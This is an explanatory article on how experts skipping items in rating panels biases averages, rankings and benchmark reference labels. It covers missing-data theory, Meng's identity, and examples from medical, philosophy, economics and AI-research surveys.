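# Skipped items in expert rating studies: how selective non-response biases panel judgements and the benchmarks built on them

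## What a rating panel with skipped items records

In an expert rating study, researchers ask each specialist in a group to give a score or verdict on every item in a list. The items might be an AI model's answers to medical questions, or research areas competing for the same funding. Some studies report the average scores as a summary of expert opinion. Others turn the ratings into reference labels, the verdicts used to mark a model right or wrong on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions).

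Few specialists can judge everything on a long list, so organisers often let them skip items. Survey researchers call the resulting gaps item nonresponse. Gaps that fall evenly mainly reduce a study's precision, but uneven gaps are more serious. If cardiologists skip the neurology questions while neurologists answer everything, the neurology scores come from neurologists alone and the cardiology scores come from everybody. A reader who sees both sets of scores attributed to one panel will assume that the same people gave them.

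### A small rating grid

The panel is the set of experts the organisers asked to rate, whether or not they rated every item. Their answers go in a rating grid with one row per expert and one column per item. A skip is an expert's choice not to rate an item they were offered, and it leaves a cell empty.

The grid below is invented. Five physicians score six answers from an AI model on a scale of 1 (wrong or unsafe) to 5 (correct and complete). Items H1 to H3 are about the heart, and N1 to N3 are about the nervous system.

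| Expert | Field | H1 | H2 | H3 | N1 | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neurology | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | skip (3) | 4 |
| B | Neurology | 4 | 3 | not offered | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | Cardiology | 5 | 2 | 4 | skip (4) | 2 | 4 |
| D | Cardiology | 4 | lost | 5 | skip (4) | 3 | 4 |
| E | General practice | 4 | 3 | 4 | skip (4) | 2 | 4 |

The bracketed numbers are the ratings the physicians would have given for the items they skipped. No real study has these numbers, so an analyst would receive 24 ratings and six blanks.

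Four of those blanks are skips, all in neurology. The skip rate (the share of offered ratings that experts skipped) is therefore 4 out of 15 (27%) for neurology and 0 out of 14 for cardiology. An analyst who counted every blank as a skip would calculate a skip rate of 2 out of 15 (13%) for cardiology and think the two topics more alike than they are.

### Four kinds of gap

Some experts never join, and they leave no row at all. The National Research Council's *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002) separates noncoverage, where members of the target population are not on the list from which the researchers draw their sample, from unit nonresponse, where someone on the list supplies no data. Expert panels suffer from both. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, sought ratings of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part.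 Strictly, the panel has 515 members, of whom about 460 left a whole row blank. (The exact number is uncertain, because some invitees may have forwarded the anonymous survey to others.)

Noncoverage is harder to see. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) presents MedQADE, a benchmark built from flashcards for the general medical examination, with 3,800 German medical questions and answers from five language models. Ten physicians, all coauthors, supplied the ratings. Of the ten coauthors with a medical doctorate, eight work in neurology departments and none lists a department of dermatology or obstetrics, so the panel may have had no specialist to rate or skip questions from either field.

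Other cells are empty because the organisers never offered the item to that expert. Each of MedQADE's nine primary physicians received 1,000 of the 3,800 questions. Of these, 200 formed a core that everyone rated, and the other 800 were each shared by two primary physicians. About three quarters of the nine physicians' grid was therefore blank before rating began. The practice dates back at least to a 1983 study of income equality, described in de Leeuw's *Prevention Is the Better Cure* (1999), in which each respondent rated only some of 720 short stories about people and their incomes. Researchers can account for such gaps in their analysis because they control them and know the rule behind them.

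Other blanks are true skips, where an expert was shown the item and chose not to rate it. An expert who gives up partway leaves a related pattern, with every item blank from that point on. De Leeuw treats this as a separate category, partial nonresponse, and it reflects the expert's patience more than anything about a particular item.

The remaining blanks come from errors, such as an unreadable form, a score outside the permitted range, or an expert accidentally clicking past a question. Philipp and colleagues excluded missing and unparseable ratings from their analyses. In the invented grid, D rated H2 but a fault destroyed the score, so the blank is not evidence about D's willingness to judge.

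### What "abstain", "don't know" and silence record

Organisers give experts various ways to decline to rate an item. These can all look the same in the processed data, even though they carry quite different information.

In MedQADE, physicians could mark an answer correct, incorrect or "Abstain", and the guidelines reserved "Abstain" for raters who lacked the expertise to judge with confidence. An abstention therefore records that the physician saw the item and, under the guidelines, why they didn't judge it. The recorded reason may not be the real one, because a specialist who knew the field well but found the question ambiguous had no separate label to choose.

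"I don't know" may come from someone who has never studied the matter, or from someone who has studied it for years and finds the evidence evenly balanced. An early survey of professional philosophers separated these cases. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists "insufficiently familiar with the issue", "agnostic/undecided", "the question is too unclear to answer" and a plain skip among the available responses. Published results can easily merge such responses again. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the question on a priori knowledge has 1,749 answers from 1,785 respondents, and a single count of 36 covers both those who skipped and those who called themselves insufficiently familiar.

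A silent skip carries no reason at all, and no proof that the expert read the item.

When respondents choose topics at the start, one decision can empty several cells at once. O'Brien and colleagues first asked respondents to pick from 20 categories, each holding three to seven research areas, and showed them only the areas in the categories they picked. For each area shown, respondents could tick "Don't Know" or move on without answering. The researchers told them to choose categories that matched their expertise, but also that each category would take about ten minutes and that they could decide how much time to spend. Respondents may therefore have left a category out because it was outside their field or because they were short of time. The survey's 546 assessments fill roughly one in ten cells of a grid with 53 rows and 105 columns.

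The top-ranked area, on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, shows two of these routes. Three people rated its importance and four rated its tractability, so at least one person who reached the page left the importance question blank or ticked "Don't Know". Most of the other 49 or so presumably never saw the question. The published count of three does not distinguish between these cases.

Data files can merge the categories in other ways. The British Election Study's *How are missing/not applicable/don't know responses dealt with?* explains that its voter survey stores "don't know" as 9999, but uses one missing code both for questions a respondent skipped and for questions the questionnaire routed them past. An analyst therefore can't tell from that code whether a respondent chose not to answer or was never asked. Forgetting to recode the 9999 also distorts averages, though this mistake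 is easier to notice, since four ratings of 3 and one "don't know" would give a mean just above 2,000.

Whether a "don't know" is missing data depends on the study's purpose. De Leeuw's example is an election poll, where not knowing how one will vote is a real answer, whereas a "don't know" about one's income gives the researcher no information. Researchers studying how settled a field is should count undecided experts as findings, but those who need a score for each item have to treat the same responses as gaps.

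### What the study means to estimate

Whether a missing rating does harm depends on the target quantity, which is what the study is meant to estimate. Expert panels commonly estimate one of the following.

The whole panel's mean is the average of the ratings that all its members would have given if no one had skipped an item. If a survey has hundreds of blank rows, its authors need to say whether the panel includes everyone invited or only those who replied.

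The mean among experts in the field covers only people competent to judge the item, so it needs a test of competence that does not depend on who answered. If a study defines the experts in a field as the people who chose to rate it, the mean among raters equals the mean among experts by definition, and skipping can never create a gap between them. The AI research survey comes close to this because respondents chose their own categories. Each average describes the people who picked that category, so a comparison between two areas may be a comparison between two groups of respondents.

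An item has a correct verdict when an answer to it can be right or wrong, and the ratings are only evidence of that verdict. This is the case in MedQADE, which takes its reference labels from the majority of the physicians who did not abstain. There is no comparable answer key for whether a research area deserves a 4 or a 5 for importance.

Columns N1 and N2 of the invented grid show how much the choice matters. Suppose the AI's answers to both are in fact inadequate, and an answer passes if more than half of its raters give it at least 4.

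| Item and target quantity | If nobody had skipped | From surviving ratings |
|---|---|---|
| N1, whole panel's mean | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| N1, neurologists' mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| N1, verdict | pass (wrong) | fail (right) |
| N2, whole panel's mean | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| N2, neurologists' mean | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| N2, verdict | fail (right) | fail (right) |

The three physicians from outside neurology skipped N1. The remaining ratings are therefore a poor estimate of what the whole panel thinks, but the neurologists' mean is unaffected. The skips also make the panel's verdict correct, because the three would have outvoted the two neurologists who could see the mistake. A neurologist skipped N2. Her unseen rating of 3 equalled the average of the other four, so the panel's mean doesn't change, but the neurologists' mean now rests on B's rating alone and is a full point too high.

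The skip rate alone can't establish whether skipped ratings have made a label wrong. N1, for example, gained a correct label when three of its five ratings were missing.

### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

The standard vocabulary for gaps goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. For a single cell of the grid, let Y be the rating the expert would give, whether or not anyone sees it. Let R be 1 if the expert gave the rating and 0 if not. Let X be the recorded data that bear on the cell, such as the expert's field, the item's topic and the expert's other ratings. The response probability is the chance that R equals 1.

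Ratings are missing completely at random (MCAR) when that chance depends on neither the rating nor anything on record:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

If a server loses one rating in twenty, regardless of who gave it or what it was, the lost ratings are missing completely at random (MCAR). Randomly assigning items to experts also produces MCAR gaps, as in MedQADE, which randomly assigned questions to its nine primary physicians.

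They are missing at random (MAR) when the chance may vary with the recorded data but, once those are known, does not vary further with the rating:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Suppose cardiologists skip neurology items more often than neurologists do, but the cardiologists who skip an item would have scored it no differently from the cardiologists who rate it. If the study recorded each expert's field, the gaps are MAR. Despite the name, such gaps need not be random in the everyday sense. In MedQADE, the tenth physician rated a question outside the shared core only when the first ratings left at least one of its five answers without a majority. Recorded responses fully determine which of the tenth physician's cells are empty, so the gaps are MAR and far from MCAR. Comparing the tenth physician's average with the others' would therefore compare scores on disputed questions with scores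 on a random draw.

Skipped ratings are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of a skip depends on the rating the expert would have given, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Physician A may have skipped N2 because she was leaning towards a poor score and did not want to give one without a firm reason. She would have rated the answer if she had been leaning towards a 5. The other recorded data would be the same in both cases.

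Rubin framed the MAR condition for a whole grid as a thought experiment, which *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) restates formally. The surviving ratings and the pattern of blanks stay fixed while the blank cells take every possible value in turn, starting with a 1 for A on N2, then a 2, and so on. The data are MAR if the probability of that pattern of blanks is the same whatever values fill the cells. If A would have been more likely to skip N2 with a 1 in mind than with a 5, the data are not MAR.

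Seaman and colleagues also note that Rubin's paper does not contain the term MCAR. It pairs "missing at random" with a second condition, "observed at random", and the two together are equivalent to one current version of MCAR. Later authors have used MAR in two senses. Rubin's version concerns only the blanks that actually occurred, while a stronger version covers every pattern of blanks that might have occurred. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, call the stronger one "missing always at random". Suppose the members of a panel tend to skip items when they dislike an answer, but happened to rate everything this time. The complete grid is MAR in Rubin's sense because it has no blanks. The procedure that produced it still fails the stronger condition, which matters to a benchmark team that plans to rerun the panel.

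### When the analyst may ignore the skipping

Rubin called a missing-data process ignorable when an analyst can model the ratings alone and reach the same conclusions as from a joint model of ratings and skips. Two conditions are enough if the analyst works from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of the model's unknown parameters. The gaps must be MAR, and the parameters that govern skipping (φ) must be distinct from those that govern the ratings (θ), in the sense that no value of one rules out any value of the other. Write Yₒ for the surviving ratings and R now for the whole pattern of blanks. The likelihood then splits in two:

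P(R, Yₒ | X) = P(R | X, Yₒ; φ) × P(Yₒ | X; θ)

The first factor does not contain θ, so it rescales the likelihood without changing which values of θ fit the data best, and the analyst can drop it. The parameters are not distinct if, for instance, a single trait, strictness, determines both how low an expert scores and how often that expert skips. The blanks would then carry information about θ, which an analyst who ignored them would lose. In a Bayesian analysis, the corresponding requirement is that θ and φ are independent in the prior.

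Ignorability applies only to a model that uses X, and it does not make the plain average of the surviving ratings correct. Suppose ten neurologists would each give an item 2, ten other physicians would each give it 4, and half of the other physicians skip it by coin toss. The gaps are MAR given field. The average of the 15 surviving ratings is 2.67, but the panel's mean is 3.0. To recover that mean, the analyst has to average within each field first. Rubin's general conditions for inferences based on how an estimate would vary from sample to sample also include "observed at random", which the coin toss among non-neurologists does not meet.

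MAR can also hold when the remaining ratings are of little use. If every physician outside neurology always skips N1, field alone explains the blanks, so MAR holds. But there are then no ratings from outside neurology to use in estimating how those physicians would have rated the item.

### Recording more can change the label

Which of the three labels applies to a blank cell depends on what else the study recorded. Suppose physician A skips items when her confidence is low, and she would also tend to give those items low scores. If the study records only her field and the item's topic, her skips depend on the unseen rating and the blanks are MNAR. Suppose the organisers also ask every expert for a confidence level on every item, including the ones they skip. If, among equally confident experts in the same field, those who skip would have rated no differently from those who answer, then confidence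 becomes part of X and the same blanks are MAR. If A would still hold back her low scores at equal confidence, recording confidence reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Conversely, a team that removes the experts' specialties from its data before release can turn a MAR gap into an MNAR one for everyone who uses the file. Anonymity can cause a similar problem. O'Brien and colleagues note that they could not check whether experts favoured their own research areas because their survey was anonymous. Forty-three of the 53 respondents answered optional questions about their background, but 84% of the answers on expertise were "machine learning/AI" or "computer science/engineering". A specialist in hardware security and a specialist in the inner workings of language models could tick the same box, so the data on expertise would not distinguish them even if they skipped items for different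 reasons.

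## Why experts skip, and whether those who answer judge differently

Recording experts' specialties helps explain skipped items only if specialty affected the decision to skip. A cardiologist may skip neurology items because she knows little neurology, in which case her specialty explains the blanks. But if she skips them because a friend's work is under review, her specialty doesn't explain the blanks, and the missing scores are probably low. Comparisons between topics are most at risk of bias when the reason for skipping is more common in one topic than in another and is also associated with higher or lower ratings.

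### Reasons for leaving an item blank

Lack of knowledge is the reason most organisers have in mind, and it varies enormously by topic. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, only 15 of the 1,785 philosophers skipped the question of whether God exists or called themselves unfamiliar with it, and only 10 did so on whether philosophy makes progress. The count was 370 (21%) for the choice between classical and non-classical logic, 662 (37%) for theories of time and 714 (40%) for Newcomb's problem. (In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. You must decide whether to take it alone or together with a second box that holds a thousand.)

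For its question on free will, PhilPapers also reports the two responses separately for a subset of departments comparable to those in its 2009 survey. In that subset, 1.39% of respondents said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue and 0.15% skipped the question, a ratio of about nine to one. The ratio could be quite different on a question that fewer philosophers have studied.

It is harder to say whether experts who skip an item because they don't know the topic would have rated it differently from those who answer. A philosopher who has never encountered Newcomb's problem has no view on it, and her rating would depend on how much the organisers explained first. An expert who knows a little usually leans one way, and may lean differently from the specialists because she has read different things. Recording each expert's field captures part of that difference.

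Other experts know the field but still can't judge the item, because the wording is unclear or the case is hard. On the PhilPapers question about free will, about 44 philosophers called the question too unclear to answer and about 80 were undecided, while 27 skipped it or were unfamiliar with it. PhilPapers counts the first two groups as respondents, but many of them would presumably have skipped the question if that had been the only alternative to answering, as would a physician who abstains from a hard medical question. This reason applies more to single items than to whole topics, although some topics contain more hard cases than others. When experts grade AI answers, skips of this kind are probably related to the rating. A rambling answer is harder to assess than a clear one and also tends to deserve a lower score, so the skips would remove low scores.

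Experts may also skip questions that don't interest them, even when they know enough to answer. Respondents to the 2020 survey had to answer 50 questions and could volunteer for up to 50 more. Of the 1,785 respondents, 522 stopped at the minimum and 925 answered all 100. Those who answered more were slightly more likely to be men and to belong to the analytic tradition (correlations of 0.13 and 0.12), and on some questions the volunteers' views differed from those of philosophers who had been assigned the same questions at random. How much this matters depends on what the study asks. A physician who finds dermatology dull can still tell whether an answer about eczema is correct, but a researcher who finds an area of AI safety dull may well think it unimportant, and O'Brien and colleagues asked their respondents to rate importance, among other things.

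Fear of being wrong depends on who will see the answer and on the consequences of a mistake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested small financial consequences in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Members of the public answered six difficult questions about films, and some of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among participants without AI help, the stakes raised the share of questions left unanswered from 32% to 41% in one experiment. The rises in two other experiments were smaller, from 17% to 21% and from 35% to 39%, and could have been due to chance.

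Losing 10 cents is very different from looking foolish in front of colleagues, and the experiments did not test reputational stakes. If those stakes have an effect in the same direction, they should suppress unusual ratings most, because an expert who agrees with the rest of the panel risks little by answering. The remaining ratings would then show more agreement than there is on the panel. The effect would also vary by topic, because some disputes are more heated than others.

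An expert who skips an item to avoid criticising somebody is by definition withholding a low score, so this reason is the one most directly connected to the missing rating. It is most likely in small fields, where raters know the people whose work they are judging. It is very hard to establish how often this happens. The answer options for the 2009 survey, as PhilPapers lists them, include no label for reluctance, so a reluctant philosopher had to skip or give some other reason. A panel that offers only "I lack the expertise" as an alternative to a rating encourages reluctant experts to claim ignorance.

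Fatigue depends mainly on where an item comes in the list, but organisers can tie it to topic by grouping the items. If all the neurology questions come last, tired cardiologists and neurologists will both skip some of them, and the skip rate will make neurology look difficult. Shuffling the items separately for each expert spreads those skips across topics, but it doesn't make the experts who keep answering representative of those who tire.

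### Specialists and other philosophers

Almost nobody skipped the question about God, so its results show what a panel would have lost if the non-specialists had skipped it.

Of the philosophers who chose either theism or atheism in 2020, about 22% chose theism. The share was 78% among specialists in the philosophy of religion and 17% among everyone else. If all the non-specialists had said they were insufficiently familiar with the question, the survey would have reported a large theist majority, and readers could not have told from the remaining answers that most of the profession disagreed.

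The survey contains many comparisons of this kind. The percentages below leave out respondents who chose none of the listed positions.

| Specialty | Position | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | God exists | 78% | 17% |
| Philosophy of religion | Design explains why physical constants permit life | 74% | 13% |
| Aesthetics | Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% |
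| Decision theory | Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% |
| Logic | Classical logic | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy of science | Scientific realism | 77% | 84% |
| Metaphilosophy | There is no philosophical knowledge | 12% | 4% |

Specialists clearly judge differently on some questions, but not always in their own subject's favour. Aestheticians are more likely than others to think that aesthetic value is objective, which gives their discipline something firm to study. But philosophers of science are less inclined than their colleagues to accept scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is. Specialists in metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy itself, are more likely to say that philosophy has produced no knowledge. So "specialists favour their own field" is a poor general rule, at least for questions like these. The table has no questions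 about how much a field matters or how much money it should get, where self-interest would be more obvious.

An expert's field also predicts their views on questions outside it. PhilPapers cross-tabulates specialties with positions on free will, including libertarianism, which holds that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. Of the 132 philosophers of religion who took a side on that view, 76 accepted it (58%), compared with 242 of the 1,460 other philosophers (17%). Knowing more about arguments for God's existence seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A specialty comes with background commitments, so an analyst who uses specialty to measure competence will also be measuring those commitments.

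A high skip rate need not distort the result much. About 44% of the philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem would take one box. If the 714 with no recorded view split the same way as the non-specialists who answered, the figure would rise only to about 45%, because decision theorists are a small minority of those who answered. This assumes that philosophers who have never thought about the problem would respond like non-specialists who have, which nobody has checked.

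### Economists who answer outside their field

Panels of economists instead ask the same people about every subject. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, describes one run by the University of Chicago's business school. The organisers chose the panel's members from seven leading economics departments for their policy expertise and for geographic and political diversity. Each week members could agree with a statement, disagree or say they were uncertain, and they had to rate their confidence.

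The confidence rating helps to separate economists who find the evidence mixed, and can be confident in that uncertainty, from those who don't know the literature. The analyst can compare the two groups only because the less informed economists answered instead of skipping.

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, expected agreement to grow as evidence accumulates, and perhaps to come sooner among people who work in the relevant field. Their results for 80 of the panel's questions partly support this. According to their VoxEU summary, *Views among economists*, disagreement was much more common where economists had done little or no research on the question.

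Where there is plenty of research, a trade economist and a labour economist tend to give similar answers, so losing one of them changes the average little. Answers vary more on thinly researched questions, so the average depends more on who responds. Experts also have good reason to skip these questions, because they have little evidence to go on. Skipping may therefore affect a study most on its newest and least settled items, although the economists' results show only how much answers vary, not who would have skipped.

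Gordon and Dahl also looked for groups of economists who agreed with one another and disagreed with the rest, and found none. That is reassuring about the panel as a whole, but it is weaker evidence against partiality within a field, because an economist who overrates her own subject on two questions out of 80 would hardly show up as a member of such a group. They did find that younger economists were somewhat more likely to disagree with the consensus. If junior members of a panel also skip more, perhaps because they have more to lose, the remaining ratings will exaggerate how far the profession agrees.

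### When an AI offers an answer

All of these reasons depend on an unsure expert having only her own knowledge to fall back on, but many raters now have an AI model open in another window. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on how access to AI affects people's willingness to say "I don't know".

The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. The researchers picked them because the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. A drop in "I don't know" answers therefore couldn't be explained by participants sensibly trusting a reliable source. Participants could decline any question, and the researchers counted blanks and random typing as declining. Participants with AI access chose whether to ask for advice in the first four experiments, but in the last one the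 advice appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In experiment 3, with no money at stake, participants without AI answered 68% of the questions and got 28% of all questions right, so about two in five of their answers were correct. Participants with AI answered 98% and got 11% of all questions right, so about one in nine of their answers were correct. They also missed some questions they would otherwise have got right. Yet people with AI were more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 in experiment 2 without stakes, compared with 30 for people without it.

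Putting 10 cents at stake on each question helped a little in experiment 3. Participants with AI access asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

These percentages can't be assumed to hold for a panel of physicians, because the participants were recruited online for a base payment of 30 pence, the questions were film trivia, and the advice was deliberately wrong. The experiments don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, as it would be on many medical questions put to a current model. In that case, a fall in skipping might come with more correct ratings.

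Specialists should also be harder to sway within their own field. A cardiologist looking at a neurology item is closer to the participants' position, because she is unsure, could decline to answer, and can get a fluent answer with one click. A physician who grades AI answers sees a fluent answer whether or not she asked for it, although her task is to find fault with it.

If the effect does extend to experts, AI help would hide gaps in a panel's expertise. The skip rate would fall close to zero, and the organisers might conclude that their panel was competent across every topic. Items that experts would otherwise have skipped would instead have ratings taken from a model, and methods for handling missing data could not correct this because no data would be missing. A benchmark built on such ratings could also favour any model that makes the same mistakes as the one the raters consulted. Organisers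 should therefore record whether each rater used AI help and on which items.

A confidence question can help explain who skips, but it may also change who skips. Without AI or stakes, participants in experiment 2 declined 17% of the questions, well below the 36% and 44% in the first two experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the confidence question, which followed every answer, had encouraged people to guess. When they dropped it in experiment 3, the rate rose again to 32%. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different groups of people.

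### Should the less informed step aside?

Many organisers see skipping as an advantage. They reason that people who know little about an item add mistakes to the average. They also expect these people to usually realise how little they know and to skip the item if allowed, which leaves the judgement to those best placed to make it. MedQADE's abstention rule rests on the same reasoning.

The film experiments support the claim that people have some sense of their own ignorance. In experiment 3, when participants without AI had money at stake, wrong answers fell from about 40% of questions to 32%, while right answers barely changed (28% and 27%). Most of the answers they withheld would apparently have been wrong. These questions had clear right answers, though, and an expert's sense of her own competence may be less reliable on questions of judgement.

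*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay on the PhilPapers result about God, applies the same reasoning to a whole profession. It argues that the relevant experts are philosophers of religion, since most other philosophers have not studied the arguments in depth, and so disputes the common use of the profession's atheist majority as evidence against theism. If that is right, the 78% among philosophers of religion carries more weight than the 17%, and the survey would have been a better guide if everyone else had skipped the question.

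People choose a field partly because it interests them, and often because they already believe there is something in it. Someone with a strong religious faith has an obvious reason to take up the philosophy of religion, whereas a convinced atheist may see little point in a career in it. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed philosophers of religion about how upbringing and education influence their work, and notes that critics often regard such influences as especially harmful in this field. Studying religious arguments might also turn some atheists into theists. Comparing specialists with non-specialists at a single moment can't show whether the specialists' beliefs led them to the field or came from studying it. To tell, a study would need data on what they believed before they specialised.

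Medicine has less of this problem, because few people become neurologists out of a prior conviction about the right dose of an epilepsy drug. Specialists can still favour the treatments they provide, but on most factual items their extra knowledge should influence their answers more than their loyalties do.

A simple model shows when it helps for the others to step aside. Suppose that four specialists and sixteen other experts rate an item that has a correct score. Each rating is off for two reasons. One is an error that everybody in the group shares, such as a common misconception or a common loyalty. The other is an individual error, which differs at random from person to person. For a group of n people with shared error b and individual errors of standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the group's average is

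b² + s²/n

Adding people shrinks only the second term. Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points for specialists and 1.2 points for the others, who know less. The last two columns of the table give each average's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error).

| Specialists' shared error | Others' shared error | Specialists' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
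| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.8 too high | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 too high | None | 0.56 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the sixteen less informed experts do no harm because there are enough of them for their large individual errors to cancel out. In the second row they do harm because they share a misconception, as the three physicians from outside neurology did on item N1 of the invented grid. The third row is the case that worries critics of self-selected panels. The specialists make smaller individual errors than anyone else, but their shared enthusiasm for their subject biases their ratings, so including the outsiders improves the panel's judgement.

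The case for skipping therefore depends on which group has the larger shared error, and knowing that non-specialists are less informed doesn't settle that. Ratings from both groups would show how much they differ, but not which group is closer to the truth. If all the non-specialists skip, even the difference can't be measured. For some medical items, an independent source of correct answers can show which group is closer, but there is no such source for whether God exists.

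Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides want to estimate different quantities, even if they accept the same survey numbers. Defenders of specialists usually want the correct verdict, and treat the mean among experts in the field as the best available evidence of it. Someone who asks what philosophers think wants the whole panel's mean. For that purpose, 22% is the right figure for theism among those who took a side, and the specialists' 78% is badly wrong, however well they know the arguments.

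People who want to measure the same thing can still disagree about whether to trust ratings from experts who chose to answer. Suppose a funder wants to know how important each area of AI safety research is, but has ratings only from people who chose to assess each area. Those people probably know best which problems are tractable and which results have held up. They have also committed part of their careers to the area, and their own grants may depend on its reputation. A high average could reflect their knowledge or their stake in the area. The funder would learn more from researchers who understand the area well but work on something else, who are among the people a self-selected panel is most likely to miss.

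## How skipping shifts averages and rankings

A funder who compares two research areas sees only the average score from the people who rated each one. If different experts skipped each area, those averages can reverse the order the whole panel would have given them, even when every rating is honest. How far an area's average shifts depends on how many experts skipped it and how much their ratings would have differed from those of the experts who rated it.

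### The bias of a surviving average

Take one item and a panel of N experts, of whom r rate the item and s skip it. Let ȳᵣ be the average of the surviving ratings and ȳₛ the average the skippers would have given. The whole panel's mean, ȳ, combines the two in proportion to their numbers:

ȳ = (r/N) × ȳᵣ + (s/N) × ȳₛ

Because r/N equals 1 − s/N, subtracting ȳ from ȳᵣ leaves

ȳᵣ − ȳ = (s/N) × (ȳᵣ − ȳₛ)

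When some experts skip an item, the error in its average rating is the skip rate multiplied by the difference between the average rating given and the average the skippers would have given. If either is zero, so is the error. Survey statisticians use "bias" to mean the average error expected over many repetitions of a survey, and the same formula approximately holds for bias.

Groves and Couper illustrate the formula in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* with invented figures for clothing spending. In every case, respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter.

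| Share who don't respond | Their average spending | Error in the respondents' average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $228 | −$1.35 |
| 5% | $501 | −$15.00 |
| 40% | $228 | −$10.80 |
| 40% | $501 | −$120.00 |

The survey in the third row lost eight times as many people as the one in the second row, but its error is smaller because the people it lost are much like the people it kept.

### A ranking that reverses

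Suppose a study asks twenty experts to rate two topics from 0 to 1. Most rate topic A, but only five rate topic B.

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who rated | 18 | 5 |
| Their average | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Experts who skipped | 2 | 15 |
| Average they would have given | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bias | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 |
| Whole panel's mean | 0.59 | 0.575 |

B leads by 0.20 in the submitted ratings, but A would lead by 0.015 if the whole panel had rated both topics. The skippers would have given both topics the same score, so they aren't unusually hostile to B. B leads because its five raters like it much more than the rest of the panel does, and its average includes almost no one else's rating.

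The ranking is wrong only as a statement about what all twenty experts think. A funder who wants the view of people who know B well might be right to use 0.80, if the five who rated B are those people.

The reversal also depends on a small difference in how B's skippers would have rated it. B would stay in first place if their average were above 0.52 instead of 0.50. An analyst can't determine from the 23 surviving ratings whether it would be, so she can only calculate limits on the two means or adjust them using further assumptions.

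### Meng's identity

Writing the same error in terms of a correlation makes it easier to compare skipping with random sampling. As before, R is 1 if an expert rated the item and 0 if not, and Y is the expert's rating, whether or not it was observed. The share of the panel who rated the item is f.

Across the whole panel, the average of R × Y is f × ȳᵣ, because skippers contribute zero. The covariance of R and Y is that average minus the product of their separate averages, which comes to f × ȳᵣ − f × ȳ. Dividing by f gives the error:

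ȳᵣ − ȳ = Cov(R, Y) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which takes only the values 0 and 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting this gives the identity published by Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

ȳᵣ − ȳ = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the panel, between whether an expert rates the item and the score they would give it. It is positive when experts with a high opinion of the item are more likely to rate it, and negative when those with a low opinion are. Meng calls it the data defect correlation and treats it as the measure of data quality.

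The square root measures data quantity. It is zero when everyone rates, 1 when half the panel does, 1.7 when a quarter does and 3 when a tenth does. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of all the panel's ratings, including the unseen ones. Meng calls it problem difficulty because one rating would be enough if all the experts agreed.

The two-topic example doesn't say how widely individual ratings vary, so suppose that σ is 0.20 for both topics.

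| Topic | ρ | √((1 − f)/f) | σ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.65 | 1.73 | 0.20 | 0.225 |

B's error is more than twenty times A's. B's smaller share of raters multiplies the error by about five, and its stronger link between rating the topic and liking it multiplies the error by a little over four.

Even if chance alone decided who rated, ρ would rarely be exactly zero. Meng shows that under simple random sampling the square of ρ averages 1/(N − 1), so a typical ρ for 20 experts is about 0.23, positive or negative. Chance could easily produce Topic A's 0.15, but it is a poor explanation for Topic B's 0.65, which is nearly three times the typical size.

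An analyst can't make this comparison with the surviving ratings alone, because R equals 1 for everyone whose rating she can see and so can't be correlated with the ratings. Pollsters can make it after an election, when the result reveals the true average. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) uses the 2024 US results to calculate ρ in each state, on the reasoning that the values should centre on zero if non-response caused no bias. A panel that rates research areas has no later result that reveals the true average.

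The identity is exact, but it assumes that the recorded ratings are what the experts think. *Big data, big problems* (2021) warns that if people misreport, an analyst who infers ρ from the total error can find a large value even in a perfectly random sample. Similarly, an expert who privately thinks her research area deserves a 3 but enters a 5 to attract funding creates an error that would remain even if nobody skipped an item.

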